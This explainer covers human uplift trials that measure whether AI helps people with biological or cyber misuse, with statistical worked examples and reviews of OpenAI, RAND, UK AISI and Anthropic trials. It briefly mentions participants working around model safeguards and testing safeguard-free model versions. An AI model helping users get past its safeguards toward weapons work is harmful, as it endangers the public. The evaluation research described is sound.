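# Human uplift trials as a measure of AI misuse risk, whatever the AI's design

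## How a human uplift trial works

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance, compared with how they would do with the tools they would otherwise have. This change is called uplift. Researchers recruit participants, give only some of them the AI system, set everyone the same task and compare the results. In trials about misuse, the task stands in for something harmful, such as a step in making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

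The design comes from medicine, where randomized controlled trials have tested treatments for decades, but researchers have only recently applied it to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials and discussed 16 studies with them, seven of which dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. AI companies have made promises that are hard to check without such trials. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Because the commitment concerns "counterfactual" assistance, checking it requires a comparison with what the same novices could have done without the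 models.

### Misuse risk, and what a test of the AI leaves out

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, treats this risk as depending on the attackers' motives, resources and constraints and on society's defences, as well as on the system itself. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. An attacker may already have a better tool for the job. The guideline therefore covers only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already there. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank explainer, pictures every attacker as someone partway up a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money and equipment. The same AI system may supply a rung that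 a novice is missing but give a state weapons programme nothing new.

Most tests of AI don't involve anyone trying to carry out an attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key. In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce something dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 language models on fraud scenarios, graded the answers for how directly a fraudster could use them, and checked whether the models pulled information together better than a basic web search. That comes closer to measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, but nobody had to do anything with the answers. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly object that red-teaming stops when the harmful text appears, before anyone has tried to act on it.

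A harmless medical experiment illustrates how much of a model's knowledge can fail to reach its users' answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them directly to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. They then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to work through scenarios with one of those models or with their usual resources at home. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group did better. The transcripts show that users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 percent of conversations. Users also often left the models' correct suggestions out of their own answers. When the researchers replaced the people with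 a language model playing the patient, scores rose and correlated only weakly with the human results.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may well ask better questions, so the size of that gap is not a reliable guide to current systems. Testing the AI alone can also underestimate how much it helps people. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial with 573 consultants on data-science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. The consultants who had ChatGPT still outscored those who did not, a benefit that a test of ChatGPT alone would have missed.

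### Building the trial

Designing a trial starts with choosing a type of attacker, because every later choice depends on it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests profiles such as an organized violent group, a single trained scientist, or a lone actor with little expertise. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants, concerns attackers below expert level. Many misuse trials use novices, people with little or no training in the field, to represent unskilled attackers. If AI could give novices the skill an attack requires, there would be far more possible attackers.

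Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins, and a student paid for an afternoon's work has neither an attacker's motives nor an attacker's patience. A novice in biology may also be a novice with chatbots. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, reports that most of the experts interviewed for it wanted participants in safety studies to have some AI training or experience. It adds that a study of the most an AI could do may need a version without safeguards (the refusals and filters meant to stop it from helping with harm).

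Researchers cannot ask participants to commit the harmful act, so they next choose a proxy, a safe task that needs the same skills. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists proxies that resemble the harmful act to different degrees, such as a harmless variant of the same procedure, one difficult step of it, or a different task that experts consider similar. Inferences about real misuse are weaker when the proxy is less like the harmful act.

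How much a trial can show about misuse risk depends largely on whether its proxy task involves tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Experts can grade a written laboratory plan, and the grades may show that AI improves planning, but not whether the writer could carry out the plan at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to cooking, where owning a good recipe book does not turn anyone into a top chef.

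The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes volunteers who mostly completed a laboratory procedure without AI, which leaves an AI system little room to help. It recommends starting from an explicit account of the risk and then adding obstacles, such as a time limit or incomplete supplies. If the task is too hard for everyone, both groups score zero. Each task also tests only one route to harm, so a finding that AI gives no help on that route doesn't show whether it helps on others.

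The researchers then decide what the comparison group may use. The treatment arm gets the AI system, and the control arm works without it, usually with only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues want the control arm to have every ordinary tool a person would really use, since any AI would look powerful compared with having no tools. This is hard to arrange now that so much everyday software contains AI. Control participants can also cheat by using a chatbot on their phone, whereas patients in the control arm of a drug trial would struggle to obtain the drug. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating.

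A computer randomly assigns each participant to an arm, often after the researchers have grouped people by skill and AI experience so that both arms get a similar mix. The main analysis then compares people by their assigned arm, even if some members of the treatment arm hardly used the AI. Dropping those people would make the comparison depend partly on who chose to use the AI, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

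In the last step, graders score the participants' work. Participants know whether they have an AI system, which may change how hard they try, but graders don't need to know. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from other fields that run randomized trials, recommends removing identifying details from each piece of work, shuffling the order, using graders with no other role in the study, and checking how far they agree. Researchers should also name their main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick a flattering one afterwards.

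### The quantity that the trial estimates

Every participant has two possible results. Write Y(1) for the result a person would get with the AI system and Y(0) for the result the same person would get without it. If the task is pass or fail, each is 1 or 0. Uplift is the average difference over everyone in the population of interest:

Uplift = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both numbers for one person, because someone who has done the task with AI is no longer new to it when they try it without AI. The trial instead estimates the average of Y(1) from the treatment arm and the average of Y(0) from the control arm.

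That substitution is legitimate only if the arms are alike apart from the AI. Suppose participants chose for themselves, and the keener and more skilled ones took the AI. They would have done better without it too. The gap between the groups would then equal the AI's effect on those who chose it plus their head start:

Observed gap = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among AI users + (average Y(0) among AI users − average Y(0) among the others)

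Random assignment makes the term in round brackets zero on average, because it is unrelated to participants' skill, motivation or luck, including any unmeasured traits. It also makes the treatment arm a fair sample of all the participants, so the remaining term is the uplift itself. The trial also requires that one participant's result not depend on which arm another is in, as it would if participants shared tips, and that everyone in the treatment arm get the same treatment.

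Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the term "treatment effect". In the medical experiment with 1,298 people, for example, access to a model lowered the rate at which people named a relevant condition. Uplift is also distinct from learning. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that their consultants answered technical questions any better after losing access to ChatGPT. This offers little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can keep using the chatbot.

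### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial of 200 novices, 20 of the 100 with AI succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it. Researchers can express the effect in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20% − 10% | 10 points | 0.2 to 19.8 points |
| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2.0 | 0.99 to 4.05 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 2.25 | 0.99 to 5.09 |

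The difference, ten more successes for every hundred people, is the uplift in the formula above. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. When AI helps, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio, and the gap grows from very small when success is rare to large when success is common. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with AI got 77.5 percent of diagnoses right and those without it got 32.4 percent, a risk ratio of about 2.4. The published odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, is 7.0, and reading it as "seven times as likely" would greatly overstate the effect.

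Ratios also don't show the absolute size of an effect. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent both give a risk ratio of 2.0, though the second adds forty times as many successes. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour the ratio as the main measure, treat an infinite value as a sign that the AI has given people a wholly new capability. On one of the rheumatology cases, 85.3 percent of students with AI found the diagnosis and none of the 34 without it did. But zero out of 34 is compatible with a true success rate of around 8 percent, so the ratio may be infinite merely because the control arm was small.

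The averages also don't show who gained. Ten extra successes could mean that AI helped ten people succeed and caused nobody to fail, or that it helped fifteen succeed and caused five to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Nobody can tell from the trial which happened, and the difference might matter a good deal to a policymaker worried about a few determined attackers.

### Chance, error and the number of participants

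Another 200 novices would have produced slightly different numbers. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. In the invented trial, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 20 points. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers have called results below 0.05 statistically significant. On the same data, a common test gives a p-value of 0.048, and a more cautious one (Fisher's exact test) gives 0.073. The result is therefore significant by one test but not the other, which is a good reason to report the interval and avoid the word "significant".

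Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10 to 20 percent. By the usual approximate formula, a trial with 100 people per arm will reach the 0.05 significance threshold only about half the time. Power of 80 percent requires about 200 people per arm, and 95 percent requires about 330. The median study among those that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. If they were split evenly between two arms, the trial would detect this effect about three times in ten. A finding of "no significant uplift" from such a trial is weak evidence of safety, and a decision-maker can learn more from the top end of the confidence interval.

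Methodologists disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, to keep false positives out of a young field. At that threshold, the invented trial's power drops to about 20 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and ask for 95 percent power, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their argument is stronger where a null result would help to clear a model for release. The number of participants needed to meet their standard depends on how much uplift counts as worrying. They give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting that takes about 30 people per arm if 10 percent of the control arm succeeds, but about 470 if only 1 percent does.

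### The same formula for any treatment

The arithmetic is the same if the trial tests a textbook, a search engine or a human tutor instead of an AI system. For a textbook, Y(1) is a novice's result with it. If 20 of 100 novices succeed with the textbook and 10 of 100 without, the difference is again 10 points, the risk ratio 2.0 and the odds ratio 2.25, with the same intervals and the same power. Y(1) and Y(0) can also be results with two different AI systems. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, randomly assigned people to spend eight hours speeding up a program with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6.

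This leads to the claim that the uplift trial is architecture-neutral, meaning that researchers can use it without knowing or assuming how an AI system is built or trained. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* comes closest to stating this in print, in a footnote that calls its recommendations "methodological rather than system-specific" and extends them to any AI system, general-purpose or specialized. According to the claim, the same trial would work for today's language models, a narrow tool that designs molecules, and a future AI based on principles nobody has thought of yet, as long as people can use the system and researchers can withhold it.

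## OpenAI, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute: trials of written plans

A written plan is the easiest proxy for a biological attack to test. Participants need only a computer, graders can score the answers in days, and nobody handles anything dangerous. Two early uplift trials, both published in early 2024, used this proxy. Newer models have long since replaced the mid-2023 models they tested, so the scores are now of historical interest. The argument over how to interpret them still matters because the same problem arises in every later trial with a small sample and a null result.

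### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to work with the internet alone and 25 to work with the internet and GPT-4.

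Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: idea, acquisition, growth, preparation and release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. Participants did the tasks in random order during supervised sessions of up to five hours, and typically finished in about three.

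A virologist who did not know which arm each answer came from scored it from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including the key steps, completeness meant including the details those steps require, and innovation meant finding a new approach. An answer that missed a preliminary step got no accuracy credit for the more advanced steps that followed from it. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

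Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save either group time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low across all groups. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

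The company added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had run only that one test. The footnote probably refers to the experts, who had the larger gap. If so, the 90 percent confidence interval around their 0.88-point gap must lie entirely above zero and, because it is symmetrical, below 1.76. The true benefit to experts could then have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two points on a ten-point scale.

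The trial does not show whether AI helps experts more than students, because it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent much of their time trying to get past its safeguards. By a rough count that includes some technical errors, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions about them. Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or run code, so even the experts' results may understate what the model could have done for them.

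### The dispute over "not significant"

OpenAI compared the two arms on five measures for each of five tasks in both groups, making 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 92 percent chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The company therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If it counted all 50, each p-value had to fall below 0.001.

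The correction reduces false alarms but makes the test more likely to miss real effects. Suppose GPT-4 helped enough that an uncorrected test with 25 people per arm would detect the benefit four times in five. With a threshold of 0.001, the same test would detect it only about one time in four.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the correction was a mistake. He argued that researchers need it when they make many comparisons with no hypothesis in mind and report whichever one looks interesting. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and reported in a footnote that a single test of that hypothesis was significant. Marcus concluded that the company had understated the risk, probably by accident. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the core of the public criticism.

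Marcus has the stronger argument, because someone asking whether a model is dangerous cares first about whether it helps overall, and only then about which of five stages it helps with. Still, the footnote is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit and so make one easier to declare. The company could also have added up completeness instead of accuracy, or the students' scores instead of the experts', and a reader who picks the most striking total afterwards is cherry-picking a little too. OpenAI could have settled the matter by naming total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand.

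Some of the essay's other arguments are weaker. Experts' results favoured GPT-4 on all five tasks, and Marcus compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens by chance one time in 32. But coin flips are independent, whereas the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If random assignment happened to put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 arm, all five results would tend to favour GPT-4. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but the appendix names the tests used.

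OpenAI's choice of an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the level for concern also drew criticism. In principle only a 10 meant success, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were worrying too, so it counted how many people reached 8. On almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, but again no difference was significant. Marcus called the cut-off arbitrary and objected that cut-offs discard information. With a cut-off of 8, for example, an improvement from 2 to 7 does not count. But an average can rise without anybody coming near a workable plan, so there is a case for reporting both the average and the number of people who reach the cut-off. The exact cut-off made little difference here, since OpenAI got similar results with a cut-off of 7, and on four of the five tasks hardly anyone scored 9 or 10.

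The most alarming figure in the essay comes from this analysis. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the cut-off, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus read this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. That reading rests on only five successes. If GPT-4 had made no difference, at least four of the five would still have fallen in the GPT-4 arm by chance about 17 percent of the time. This was also only one of five tasks, in one of two groups.

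OpenAI's position was closer to its critic's than the headlines suggested. The company wrote that the usual statistical methods guard against false positives, whereas in tests of dangerous models a false negative may do far more harm. It also interpreted its results as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts get information about biological threats. The trial does seem to be weak evidence of a modest benefit to experts, though it was too small to show whether the benefit was real.

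### RAND's planning exercise

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at RAND gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to write a plan of attack, whereas OpenAI's participants worked alone for an afternoon. Each team ideally had one strategist, one person who knew biology and one who knew language models. The teams played malicious groups in one of four scenarios, which set out the group's aims, target and resources. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, which the report calls LLM A or LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

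Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. They scored alone at first, then met for two days to argue over the differences and revise their scores. The researchers combined the two kinds of score into one measure of viability:

Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula scores lopsided plans lower than an ordinary average would. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations gets a 3 instead of a 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work.

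Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams with the internet alone. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, so chance could easily have produced it. Teams using LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams, at 3.64, and teams using LLM B did worse, at 2.96. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the language models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

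RAND's twelve plans are too few to support much of a conclusion about uplift. If AI had truly improved scores by a full point, the trial would have had only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 on RAND's nine-point scale is proportionally about as large as the 0.88 that OpenAI measured for experts on its ten-point scale, so the two trials hardly contradict each other, even though OpenAI's became known for finding a mild benefit and RAND's for finding none.

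The low scores in every arm are better evidence for RAND's conclusion. No plan was rated satisfactory, with or without AI. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could also be low because the task is extremely hard for anyone, or because their researchers were poor imitations of real attackers.

A team's membership seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with a language model. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, but mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully. The team also finished too late for the scoring meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point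 on average.

The chat records and interviews help explain why the models contributed so little. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its teams went back to Google. LLM B gave more information, but its teams had to check it. One of these teams said it had been getting the information it needed, but its plan received the lowest score of the 12. Users' own reports of whether AI helped them evidently can't replace a control arm.

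RAND tested models with their safeguards on, while OpenAI's experts used a model that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI gave this difference, its larger sample, and its shorter, more specific tasks as possible reasons the two studies reached different conclusions. An attacker who gets around the safeguards, or uses a model without any, is in a position closer to that of OpenAI's experts.

### The AI Security Institute's larger effect

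Nearly two years later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a much clearer result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes the institute's first two years of tests. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, far above the value of 1 that would mean no effect.

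The AI Security Institute published this figure in a single sentence, without the number of participants, the names of the models or the success rate in either arm. If the interval is a 95 percent interval from a simple count of feasible and infeasible protocols, its width implies that the study covered at least about 260 protocols. There could have been far fewer participants if each wrote several.

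The missing success rates matter more, because an odds ratio of 4.7 can describe very different situations:

| Feasible protocols without AI | Feasible protocols with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's news story on the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, says that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. This treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio, which is roughly right only if almost nobody in the control arm succeeded. The story also overstates the laboratory work when it says that the institute tested this ability in a real laboratory. The institute usually scores written protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks at least one essential component, and it then tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check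 the scale. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, gives the reasoning for such long written tests: most evaluations consist of short questions, but much of a scientific assistant's value lies in packaging complex knowledge for the person who needs it.

The contrast with 2024 probably reflects progress in AI in part, but the participants, the task and the scoring also changed. The institute's tests of models working alone also suggest progress. Models first produced feasible protocols in those tests in late 2024, more than a year after OpenAI and RAND chose the models for their trials. If a model can write a feasible protocol by itself, a novice only needs to prompt it well and copy the answer. A trial of written plans then measures little more than whether people can get the model to produce what it can already write alone.

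### From a plan to a completed act

Written answers are a biased test even of knowledge. OpenAI noticed that answers from the GPT-4 arm tended to be longer and more detailed, and suspected that this explained part of the gain in completeness. Someone searching the web may find a detail and consider it important but still leave it out, whereas a language model writes everything down. Hiding which arm an answer came from does not remove this bias, because graders still see the extra detail.

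The larger difficulty is that an attacker also has to carry out the plan. Suppose that 20 of 100 novices can write a feasible protocol without AI, and that one in ten of those 20 has the practical skill to complete the work, so two succeed. With AI, by the arithmetic in the table, 54 write a feasible protocol. If the additional 34 are as skilled in the lab as the first 20, the expected number of successes rises to 5.4. But people who needed AI to write the protocol may well be less skilled in the lab too, and if none of the 34 could do the work, the number stays at two. A 2.7-fold gain in feasible protocols could therefore mean anything from no gain in completed work to a 2.7-fold gain, or more if AI also helps during the experiment.

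Only a laboratory trial can narrow that range. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 5.2 percent of novices with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the main sequence of tasks. According to CSIS, the UK institute's figure of 4.7 "substantiated protocol writing, not production." The institute also mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more did better. But it gives no control-arm results, and the heaviest users may have been the most capable to begin with.

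Walsh similarly argues that even "mild uplift" in creating a threat may overstate the result of OpenAI's trial, because participants only had to find information. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information participants found with ordinary searches, and noted that biological terrorism has still been rare. It inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise is more likely to be what stops people. If that is right, the lack of a better plan was not stopping many attackers.

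A good plan still helps an attacker. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which offers a way to estimate risk from test results, treats the ability to make a pathogen and the ability to plan an attack with it as separate conditions. A trial like RAND's mainly tests planning, while a laboratory trial mainly tests the ability to make the pathogen. Companies have also kept running written trials, and Anthropic has used them when deciding on safeguards.

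A bad plan does not prove that an attempt would fail. OpenAI's graders withheld credit for everything that followed from a missed early step because they reasoned that the mistake would stop the work. In a laboratory, though, people often notice that a step has failed and try again. Marcus raised this point about the time limit too, arguing that a determined group could work together for months and learn by trial and error, while each of OpenAI's participants had one session and submitted one set of answers.

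## Anthropic: trials used to decide on safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used uplift trials to help decide which safeguards a new model needs. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary pledge not to release certain models until it had protections that matched their risks. One level of protection, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. It adds measures to stop the model from assisting with such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model.

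Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Perrigo's TIME report, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the policy's first real test. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial, presumably because OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was too old to count by then.

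### The trial behind the Opus 4 decision

In its system card, or report on model tests, for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two outside firms supplied the participants. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment.

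| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had run the same trial for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deloitte then updated its rubric, and that model's ratio under the new version was 1.53.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, but Anthropic judged this close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and released the model with the stricter safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action". Sonnet 4, at 1.70, did not meet the ASL-3 threshold, though its group had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model.

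With so few participants, Anthropic was right not to rely on the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. The card doesn't define the ± beside the scores. If it is a standard deviation, the most favourable reading, and each group had nine people, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6. The ratio also depends as much on the control group's score as on the AI group's. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have lowered the average by that much.

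The trial was also only one of several tests, and the others gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the route to a weapon. On one of two long virology tasks that the model did without human participants, it scored 0.83, just above Anthropic's upper threshold of 0.80. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the level for concern of 27.

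Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked whether such results support the decision. The results don't show that Opus 4 could have helped a novice build a weapon, since every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures. They support the weaker claim that Anthropic could no longer rule it out, and Anthropic's policy requires safeguards unless the company can do so. A company that had to prove danger before adding safeguards could have added none based on the same results.

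### From a ratio to an amount of risk

A threshold for uplift is meant to limit harm, so somebody has to work out how much harm a given ratio implies. In its simplest form the calculation is:

Expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

Write p for the chance of success without AI and U for the uplift ratio. If AI multiplies the chance of success by U and leaves the other terms alone, then:

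Added harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × harm per success × p × (U − 1)

The added harm depends on p as much as on U. As an invented example, suppose 50 people each make one attempt per decade, a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.5.

| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Extra successes per decade | Extra deaths expected per decade |
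|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 0.00075 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 0.075 | 750 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 in 10 | 7.5 | 75,000 |

The same ratio adds ten thousand times as much harm in the last row as in the first.

A company can set a threshold by running this calculation backwards. If it will tolerate 0.1 extra successful attacks per decade and the baseline chance is 1 in 1,000, the highest acceptable ratio is 1 + 0.1 ÷ (50 × 0.001), or 3. With a baseline of 1 in 100, the highest acceptable ratio is only 1.2. A threshold such as 5 therefore makes sense only with an assumption about the baseline. Anthropic attributes its 5 and 2.8 to a "threat analysis", but the card doesn't include the baseline or the number of attackers used to derive them. Anthropic also writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates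 rely on a probabilistic model.

The formula also helps explain why a trial with novices can miss the people whose use of AI adds the most risk. If AI raises novices' chance of success tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, and novices make 500 attempts, it adds 0.45 expected successes. If experts make only five attempts and AI raises their chance from 20 to 30 percent, it adds 0.5. Yet AI multiplies the experts' chance by only 1.5, well below both of Anthropic's thresholds.

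AI might change the other terms too. People who would never have tried might do so once a chatbot makes the project look feasible, and a better plan might do more damage. An uplift trial can't detect an increase in attempts, because the researchers give everyone the task. If AI made success 2.5 times as likely and also doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of attacks would rise fivefold, but the uplift measured in the trial would still be 2.5.

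Anthropic's ratio also differs from the U in the formula because the company divided average rubric scores, which give partial credit, while the formula needs chances of success. Suppose a plan has five essential steps and the score is the chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. A score of 25 percent then means about one complete plan in 1,000, and a score of 63 percent means about one in ten, so a score ratio of 2.5 would correspond to a success ratio of about 100. But the same scores could also occur if nobody in either group could get one essential step right, as the critical failures suggest might have happened. Nobody would then succeed with or without AI, so AI would have added nothing.

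### A threshold that the trial could not reach

Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so if the control group averages c, the largest possible ratio is 1 ÷ c. With a control average of 25 percent, the limit is 4. Even if every participant with Claude had written a flawless plan, the ratio would have been below the 5 that Anthropic had set as the mark of significant additional risk.

The company offered an alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but the card does not specify what that means. If it means the difference between the two groups' averages, this criterion was also impossible to meet, because the difference could not exceed 0.75. If it means the AI group's own score, an average of 80 percent would have met it, though that is only 3.2 times the other group's average.

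This did not distort the decision on Opus 4, which depended on the lower line. Participants with Claude could have reached that line, a ratio of 2.8, by averaging 70 percent. But unless "raw uplift" meant the AI group's own score, Anthropic could only have concluded from the trial that the risk was acceptable or unclear, not that a model was clearly dangerous.

The ceiling also weakens the company's argument that its thresholds were conservative. Anthropic considered it cautious to apply a threshold meant for real attempts to written plans, because a plan is a much weaker proxy than a real attempt. This is reasonable to the extent that AI helps more with writing than with laboratory work. But partial credit holds the ratio down, because novices without AI who would almost never succeed in reality can still score 25 percent on paper.

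Researchers can avoid the problem by making the task harder, so that the control arm scores lower, or by counting only plans without a critical failure. They can also set the threshold as a difference or as an absolute level of performance. With any of these methods, they should estimate the control arm's score and then check that the threshold is still attainable. The problem will probably get worse if ordinary search engines include better AI, since that would raise the control arm's scores.

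### Trials with trained biologists

After Opus 4, the novice threshold gradually came to have little effect on Anthropic's safeguard decisions. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold, now called CB-1, and applied strong safeguards regardless. Another novice trial could hardly have changed that decision. The open question was now whether a model passed CB-2, a higher threshold for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

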